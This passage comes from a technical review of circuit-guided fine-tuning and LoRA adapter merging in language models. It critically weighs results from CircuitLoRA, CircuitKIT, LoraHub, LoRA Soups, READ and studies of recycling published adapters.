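Many methods find a circuit in the base model, freeze everything else and train only the circuit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that this relies on an out-of-date circuit and may freeze components that the model would otherwise have come to use. CircuitLoRA avoids this problem by using the circuit found after training.

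They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on tasks including arithmetic, sentiment and logic, and tracked the circuits as training went on. They define circuit distance as

distance = Σ |effect of the edge before − effect of the edge now|, summed over all edges.

Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the circuits for every task they tracked, including a pronoun task on which the model already scored over 85%. The circuits changed less on tasks the model had mastered, and MLP blocks changed less than attention. Chen and colleagues suggest that methods based on the circuit found before fine-tuning have seemed successful because people mostly use them to edit or remove facts, which depend heavily on MLP blocks.

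But their measure can't distinguish new connections from stronger ones. An edge whose effect doubles adds to the distance even if the circuit keeps the same edges. In that case, the old circuit could still be a good guide, as it was for many of the attention heads in the box task. The difference between attention and MLP blocks may also be partly because attention has many more matrices and the distance is a sum.

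If the old circuit is out of date, one could try to predict the new one. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, do this by training the model very briefly, on 1% of the data for one epoch at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. They use this small step to estimate the direction in which training will move the weights, then predict each component's causal effect further along:

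predicted effect = E(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ.

E(θ) is the component's estimated effect in the base model, whose weights are θ. Δθ is the change in the weights from the short run, and K is how many times further the full run is assumed to move them. S is the gradient of E with respect to the weights, so the formula averages the gradient at the starting weights and at the predicted final weights. The researchers average the prediction over ten values of K, then give each component a LoRA rank between 1 and 32, with higher ranks for larger predicted effects.

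With Mistral-7B, this method scored 100% on multiple-choice arithmetic and CircuitLoRA 98.6%. A comparison of ways to assign the ranks is more informative:

| Basis for the LoRA ranks | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| Circuit in the base model | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Circuit after the short run | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Predicted circuit | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The choice hardly mattered for logic. In arithmetic, nearly all the gain came from using the circuit after the short run, without extrapolation. The prediction helped more on harder arithmetic, with longer numbers or more steps.

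Some of the baselines seem weak. In a related experiment that selected individual weights, full fine-tuning scored only 15.7% on arithmetic. The questions had seven options, several of them nonsense such as "dnfidlg", so guessing would score about the same. The training settings must have suited full fine-tuning badly, and may have disadvantaged some of the other methods too.

The predictions were also not very accurate. On four tasks, only 28% to 36% of the 50 components predicted to matter most were among the top 50 after full fine-tuning, compared with 18% to 24% for the base model's circuit. Good training results therefore don't require an accurate prediction of the circuit. A few components may account for most of the benefit, since the top ten had nearly 90% of the total predicted effect.

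The method may still require a first training run, because Chen, Zhu and Wang found suitable values of K by comparing their predictions with a fully fine-tuned model. They also found a rough rule that could replace this step. K should be below about 10 if the base model already does the task well, and can be anywhere from 10 to 80 if it nearly always fails.

### Training only the circuit

A stricter use of circuits is to train only the weights in them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* with CircuitKIT, their software library for finding and using circuits. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 500 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, updating only the 30% of weights that a circuit search ranked highest. For comparison, they also trained a random 30% of the weights and, in a separate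 run, the whole model.

Fine-tuning circuits found by EAP-IG gave 67.0% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for fine-tuning either random weights or the whole model. The best circuit method beat random weights by 3 points, or nine of the 300 test questions, and another did slightly worse than random. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, selected weights scored an average of 0.1 points lower than random weights.

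Training only some of the weights preserved more of the model's general ability than training all of them, whether those weights came from the circuit or were chosen at random. Perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better, was 11.05 before training. It rose to between 11.7 and 14.1 after training only some of the weights, and to between 14.2 and 22.0 after training the whole model.

The circuit was easy to match on this task. Before training, the model scored 41.3% on the researchers' fine-tuning test but 75.5% on the same dataset under a standard evaluation. It could evidently answer many of the questions already, so training may mostly have taught it the expected format. Almost any 30% of the weights might be enough to learn that. Each result also comes from a single training run.

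The circuit scores were still useful for choosing what to remove from the model. When Seth and colleagues removed 30% of its structure instead of training it, the model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with the best circuit method and 51.9% with random removal. A poor choice matters more for removal because it destroys something the model needs, whereas training can often make up for it by using other weights.

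### Should fine-tuning change shared circuits or protect them?

Chen and colleagues expect tasks that share components to interfere with each other. If one component represents both sports and geography, for example, training on the two subjects may pull its weights in different directions. Tasks that share a component could also help each other, because improving that component would benefit both.

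Li and colleagues trained each model on one dataset and tested it on another. Performance improved in 23 of 24 cases when both datasets involved the same kind of task, such as sentiment in restaurant and film reviews. It generally fell when the kinds of task differed, such as sentiment and translation. Yet the circuits overlapped to a similar degree whether or not the tasks matched. In Llama-3.2-1B, two datasets for the same task shared 30% to 41% of their top 400 edges, and datasets for different tasks shared 20% to 35%.

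They also report that, among different kinds of task, greater overlap was associated with greater harm in all four models. They give a correlation of 0.5 for GPT-2 small. The correlations calculated from their figures for individual task pairs are about 0.55 in Qwen2-0.5B and 0.26 in Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.28 in Llama-2-7B. In that model, training on one question-answering dataset reduced a translation score by 88%, although the two tasks shared only 3.5% of their top edges.

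The training task seems to matter more than the overlap. In Llama-3.2-1B, sentiment training reduced performance on other kinds of task by an average of 81%, compared with 11% for training on question answering or translation, although the average overlap was almost the same (29% and 28%). A model trained to answer only with sentiment labels probably translates poorly whatever components it uses.

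Freezing the components that two tasks shared and training the rest of the model gave more direct evidence of interference. In nine tests on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. These gains are relative, so they can be small compared with the drop that fine-tuning caused. For example, if fine-tuning lowers a score from 50 to 10, an 80% gain raises it only to 18.

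Li and colleagues did not freeze an equal number of random components for comparison. In the CircuitKIT experiment, freezing random weights protected the model about as well as freezing the weights outside the circuit, so some of the recovery may come simply from training less of the model. Li and colleagues also don't report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task, and freezing is of little use if it prevents that learning.

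Whether to train or freeze the shared components depends on whether the two tasks need the same change. If they do, as with two sentiment datasets, training the shared components can improve both. If the tasks need different outputs and both abilities matter, it may make sense to freeze the shared components, provided the model can learn the new task with the rest. This is more likely to work when the base model already has most of the necessary circuit than when training has to build new connections through the frozen components.

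Freezing whole components may also protect more than necessary, since two tasks that share an MLP block may use mostly different neurons inside it. Freezing only the neurons that the old task needs would leave the others trainable.

Another option is to train on both tasks together, which may not require choosing components. When Chen, Zhu and Wang trained Mistral-7B on several tasks at once, full fine-tuning, which can change any weight, led to the fewest conflicting shared components. Their predicted circuits led to fewer than the other selection methods.

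## Can separately trained adapters be combined?

Training on several tasks at once requires having all the data in one place. Adapters seem to avoid this requirement. If each adapter held one skill, people could train them separately, share them, and combine the ones a new task needs.

### Sums and routers

The simplest method is task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced for whole models in 2022. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model and adds the differences back to the base model. For LoRA adapters, the differences are the products BᵢAᵢ, so

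W = W₀ + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ + …,

where each λ sets the strength of one adapter.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, learn the strengths from a few examples of the new task. They also add up the thin matrices before multiplying them. For two adapters, this gives

(w₁B₁ + w₂B₂)(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂) = w₁²B₁A₁ + w₂²B₂A₂ + w₁w₂(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms connect one adapter's inputs to the other's outputs, although neither adapter learned that connection. *Elastic Mixture of Rank-Wise Experts for Knowledge Reuse in Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats these terms as noise. The terms are also arbitrary, because the same adapter can be written with different B and A matrices. Reversing the sign of every number in both B₂ and A₂ leaves the second adapter unchanged but reverses the sign of both terms. If two adapters differed only by this reversal, merging them with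 equal weights would give zero.

Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, avoid the cross-terms by concatenation. They place the B matrices side by side and stack the A matrices, which amounts to adding the products. Their method, CAT, learns separate strengths for each layer l:

ΔWˡ = α₁ˡB₁ˡA₁ˡ + α₂ˡB₂ˡA₂ˡ.

These methods all produce one fixed set of weights. Routing instead changes the mixture with the input x. A typical router has a trained matrix R and computes

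output = W₀x + Σᵢ gᵢ(x)BᵢAᵢx, with g(x) = softmax(Rx).

AdapterFusion uses attention to weight the adapters, comparing the layer's own representation with each adapter's output. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) notes that trained routers work only for a fixed set of adapters, so adding an adapter means updating the router. Arrow needs no training and favours the adapters whose strongest input direction best matches the current activation.

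### When a sum keeps both functions

Suppose that the two channels in the earlier example, which make the tone formal for French and add comments to code, are separately trained rank-1 adapters on the same weight matrix. Their sum adds

(a₁ · x)b₁ + (a₂ · x)b₂.

If a₂ · x is zero for French text and a₁ · x is zero for code, each adapter works as it did alone. Making a₁ and a₂ perpendicular doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), and French text typically gives x = (2, 1.5), the second adapter typically adds 1.5b₂ to the output for French text.

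The effect on the model depends on the output directions and the frozen layers after them. If b₂ is the exact opposite of b₁, the push towards formality falls from 2 to 0.5. If b₂ equals b₁, the push rises to 3.5, which may be too much. If they are perpendicular, later layers may keep the two effects separate. However, a neuron that adds the effects and fires only when the total exceeds 3 would respond to the two adapters together but not to either one alone.

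Adapters in different layers can interfere too, because the earlier one changes the activations that reach the later one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list this among the ways adapters can conflict in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, and note that it can happen when the two updates look nearly perpendicular. For rank-1 adapters, the cosine similarity of the updates is the similarity of their input directions times that of their output directions, so it is zero whenever the output directions are perpendicular, even if both adapters respond to the same inputs.

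Some requests need both adapters, as when a user asks in French for a piece of code. Adding the adapters together can work if the frozen layers can handle both adapters' changes at once. But two adapters on the same matrix act in parallel, so neither can use the other's result. Adding them is therefore not enough for a task in which one skill must work on the output of the other.

### Early successes

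To test their method, LoraHub, Huang and colleagues trained adapters for FLAN-T5-large, an older Google model, on nearly 200 tasks. For each of 27 new tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, they picked 20 adapters at random and used five examples to learn how strongly to weight each one. Average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 34.7%. Putting the five examples in the prompt did better, at 37.3%, as did training a new LoRA adapter on them, at 37.7%. LoraHub's advantages were that it needed no gradients and kept the prompts short.

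About 70% of LoraHub's total gain came from three tasks on which the base model scored between 0% and 6.7%. These are multiple-choice tasks with two or three options, so those scores are far below chance. The model was probably not answering in the expected format, and the adapters may have mostly corrected that.

*LoRA Soups* provides better evidence that the skills of separately trained adapters can be combined. Prabhakar and colleagues trained one adapter for Llama-7B on mathematics and another on code, then tested how well the model could write programs to solve GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with large numbers. The base model solved 5.9% of the problems, the code adapter 8.0% and the mathematics adapter 14.2%. Combining the two adapters with CAT solved 21.1%, more than the 18.8% from training one adapter on both datasets.

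Prabhakar and colleagues argue that at least 5% of the problems were ones neither adapter could solve alone. This assumes each adapter still solves everything the base model solved. If not, the two adapters could together account for up to 22.2% of the problems, which would explain CAT's whole score. The advantage also disappeared in a test with three adapters, each trained on a different prompt format, where training on the mixed data beat every merging method.

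### Questions that need knowledge from both adapters

*Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested combination more strictly. In one of its datasets, one adapter learns that Narik's spouse is Frosk, and another learns that Frosk lives in Zint. The test is whether a model that combines the two adapters can answer correctly when asked where Narik's spouse lives.

Their theory predicts that they can't. It uses a one-layer transformer in which training changes only the output matrix. If φ(p) is the vector of hidden activations for a prompt p, the smallest rank-1 update that replaces an old answer with a new one is

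ΔW = (new − old) φ(p)ᵀ / ‖φ(p)‖².

The two-step question q partly resembles both training prompts, p₁ about the spouse and p₂ about the home. Adding the adapters therefore changes the output by

c₁(Frosk − old₁) + c₂(Zint − old₂), where cᵢ = φ(pᵢ) · φ(q) / ‖φ(pᵢ)‖².

Together, the adapters push the model towards both Frosk and Zint, but only Zint is correct. Strengthening the second adapter could fix this example, but for the wrong reason. If that adapter had learned where several people live, it would push towards the same mixture of places whichever person the question began with.

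A one-layer model can't look up a spouse and then use the result in a second lookup, so the theorem doesn't rule out composition in deeper models. Chen and colleagues therefore ran experiments on six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each dataset had 100 two-fact chains about either invented people or real people with false spouses and homes. They used new wordings for the test questions and asked the models to reason step by step.

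With one adapter for each fact, accuracy stayed below 10% in every model, whether the researchers averaged the adapters or used Arrow. But a single adapter trained on both kinds of fact also scored 0% to 11%, so the failure is not specific to combining adapters. It resembles the knowing–using gap that Dai and colleagues found after ordinary LoRA training.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues isolated the harm from merging by adding a third adapter trained directly on the two-step answers. This adapter scored 100% alone. With real names in Qwen2.5-14B, Arrow kept the 100% score, but averaging the three adapters reduced it to 23.5%.

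Combination did work when both adapters had also seen examples of the reasoning. The researchers added training examples about invented people, then tested the models on real names with Arrow:

| Extra examples in training | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 1% to 9% |
| Single facts, and two-step questions with only the answer | 1% to 12% |
| Single facts, and two-step questions with written steps | 74% to 95% |
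| The same, but for only one of the two adapters | 9% to 35% |
| Only two-step questions with written steps | 40% to 87% |
| Single facts and written steps for other pairs of relations | 43% to 92% |

The written steps probably explain the success. Once the model has written "Frosk", it only has to answer the question the second adapter learned, which is where Frosk lives. Arrow can switch adapters from one token to the next, so the model can combine the two facts in its written text without any new connection inside the network. Averaging the adapters doesn't allow this switching, and it scored only 2% to 15% even with the full set of extra examples. Whether the names were familiar also mattered. Arrow scored between 5% and 65% when the test used invented names and the extra examples used real ones.

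Chen and colleagues also trained one adapter on school mathematics problems and another on versions with one added clause, then tested the pair on problems with two added clauses. Averaging the adapters raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 5% to 10%, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 68% to 34%. A smaller mathematics model made calculation errors in 56% of its answers, up from 29%, and stopped using code, which it had previously used in 12% of them. The adapters were trained on solutions written in ordinary language, so they may have changed the model's method for the worse. Without scores for each adapter alone, it is hard to say how much of the harm came from combining them.

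The paper responds directly to the evidence from *LoRA Soups*. GSM-Hard mostly changes the numbers in familiar problems, whereas the added clauses change their structure. Chen and colleagues also tried CAT on the two-step facts in LLaMA-7B. It scored 21%, compared with 3% to 4% for the other methods, but its strengths had first been trained on half of the two-step questions. The two papers are compatible if CAT's success depended on the model writing out its reasoning as a program, where the two skills could be combined in the text.

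### Recycling adapters that strangers have published

Most studies of merging use adapters that the researchers trained themselves. For *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) instead collected 958 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct that users had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They tested the adapters on 62 tasks, including science questions, grammar and classifying tweets, with 100 labelled examples per task.

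Their main baseline was simple. Anyone with 100 examples for tuning the strengths of old adapters could also use them to train a new adapter. The base model averaged 46.7%, and the new adapters alone averaged 65.7%. The merging methods scored as follows:

| Method | Published adapters only | With the new adapter included |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 random adapters | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| LoraHub, one strength per adapter | 56.3% | 66.3% |
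| AdaMerging, one strength per adapter and matrix | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' own method | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| The same method with random numbers in place of the published adapters | – | 67.2% |

Methods that combined published adapters clearly improved on the base model, but without a new adapter they did no better than training from scratch. When the new adapter was included, the best method in the table scored 1.8 percentage points higher than the new adapter alone. Replacing the published adapters' contents with random numbers still produced a gain of 1.5 points, so those contents accounted for at most about 0.3 points.

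Liu and colleagues think the rest is a form of regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the 100 examples too closely. Standard ways of regularising the new adapter helped much less, reaching 65.9% at best. Another possibility is that the method benefits from its thousands of tunable strengths. Even with random adapters, it can scale fixed random changes to the weights, much as in measurements of intrinsic dimension. It can also adjust the new adapter's strength in each matrix, and tuning only those strengths would show how much this adjustment contributes.

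The random control always included the new adapter, so it doesn't show that the published adapters were useless without it. When only published adapters were used, choosing them by their accuracy on the task worked better than choosing at random, but the difference nearly vanished once the new adapter was included.

TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts among the rest, did no better than the base model. It was designed for fully fine-tuned models, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the poor transfer of such methods to LoRA as a recurring finding.

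The results were similar for Qwen3-4B, where the new adapters scored 66.8% and the best combination scored 68.1%. With only ten examples, a new adapter scored 54.6% alone and 58.7% when combined with old adapters using LoraHub, but prompting the base model already gave 57.8%.

To find out why earlier studies had done better, Liu and colleagues replaced the published adapters with those they had trained for the other 61 tasks. These helped more than random numbers did, but the advantage shrank as the researchers removed the most useful adapters for each task, and it was almost gone after they had removed 20. Some of the tasks are closely related, including six versions of one inference test in different languages. A carefully chosen pool is likely to contain adapters trained on related tasks, while the nearly one thousand published adapters evidently included few.

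### What newer methods achieve

Researchers who build these systems still report gains, usually by training some part of the combination. Wu and colleagues split each adapter into its rank-1 channels and trained a router to choose among them. With this method, LLaMA2-7B averaged 50.8% on tasks such as mathematics in Chinese, which combined a Chinese adapter with a mathematics adapter. Routing whole adapters gave 47.3%, and the best method that trained a new adapter gave 47.7%.

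This improves on training from scratch, and it fits what Liu and colleagues found about closely related adapters. The mathematics adapter had learned from 395,000 problems, far more than the roughly 20,000 examples available for the combined task. However, the router also trained on those examples, so the method still needs data. The division into channels is also arbitrary in ordinary LoRA.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, address this ambiguity by first rewriting every adapter in a standard form. Their method, READ, then adds adapters one at a time using

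ΔW = B_stack G A_stack,

where the stacks contain the matrices of all the adapters. If G is the identity matrix, this is the plain sum. Other entries in G connect one adapter's input directions to another's output directions, like the cross-terms in LoraHub, but here training sets their values. A new adapter may use the old ones' input directions, but may not write along their output directions.

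Li and colleagues tested READ on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with up to six adapters. READ averaged 0.774, compared with 0.458 for task arithmetic, 0.499 for CAT and 0.504 for LoraHub. The best of 14 other methods, chosen separately for each run, averaged 0.702. READ scored highest in 24 of the 32 runs, and the eight where it didn't were all on BIG-Bench Hard.

Random matrices did worse than the trained adapters in 26 of 27 comparisons, so the adapters' content mattered here. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues, who tested new tasks, because Li and colleagues tested the combined model on the tasks they had trained the adapters for. READ is therefore evidence that one model can keep several existing skills, but not that it can combine them into new ones.

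It is less clear whether READ works because of the rule in the title. Six versions with different forms and directions of connection had average scores within 0.017 of one another. The rule also can't guarantee that old skills stay unchanged, because the new adapter still adds its own output whenever it responds to an old task's inputs, as in the two-adapter example, and later layers receive the result. In practice the old skills changed little, but each addition involved training on data from all the old tasks as well as the new one. The natural comparison would be a single adapter trained on the same data, but the main results compare READ only with other ways of merging.

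*Latent Merger* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates an adapter from a document. It merges the hypernetwork's internal vectors for several documents and then generates a single adapter, rather than combining the weights of finished adapters. The adapters must come from the same hypernetwork, so the method would not help combine adapters that people have already published.

### Do adapters that share circuits combine better?

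No study has shown that sharing circuits affects how well separately trained adapters combine. The effect is hard to predict, because two adapters that work through the same attention heads might strengthen a common operation or change it in conflicting ways. Li, Sen and colleagues found both benefit and harm when they trained models on tasks with overlapping circuits, but they did not merge adapters.

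The closest work on mechanisms is *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026). It found that merging adapters can make a model write out reasoning that its fine-tuning had suppressed, and traced this to conflicting representations in the final layers. It does not relate this conflict to the circuits each adapter uses.

Similarity between weights is a poor guide to which adapters will combine well. In a test on 20 tasks, Liu and colleagues chose published adapters by how closely their weights resembled those of a new adapter, and this worked about as well as choosing at random. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) also found that greater similarity on the same measure can be associated with success under one merging method and failure under another.

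Researchers could test this directly by finding the circuits for many tasks in one base model, merging the adapters in pairs, and checking whether circuit overlap predicts how well the merged model retains each skill. They would need to compare pairs of equally similar tasks, since related tasks may combine well for other reasons. They should also measure how strongly each adapter responds to the other task's inputs, because two adapters can use the same circuit without interfering if they are never active together.
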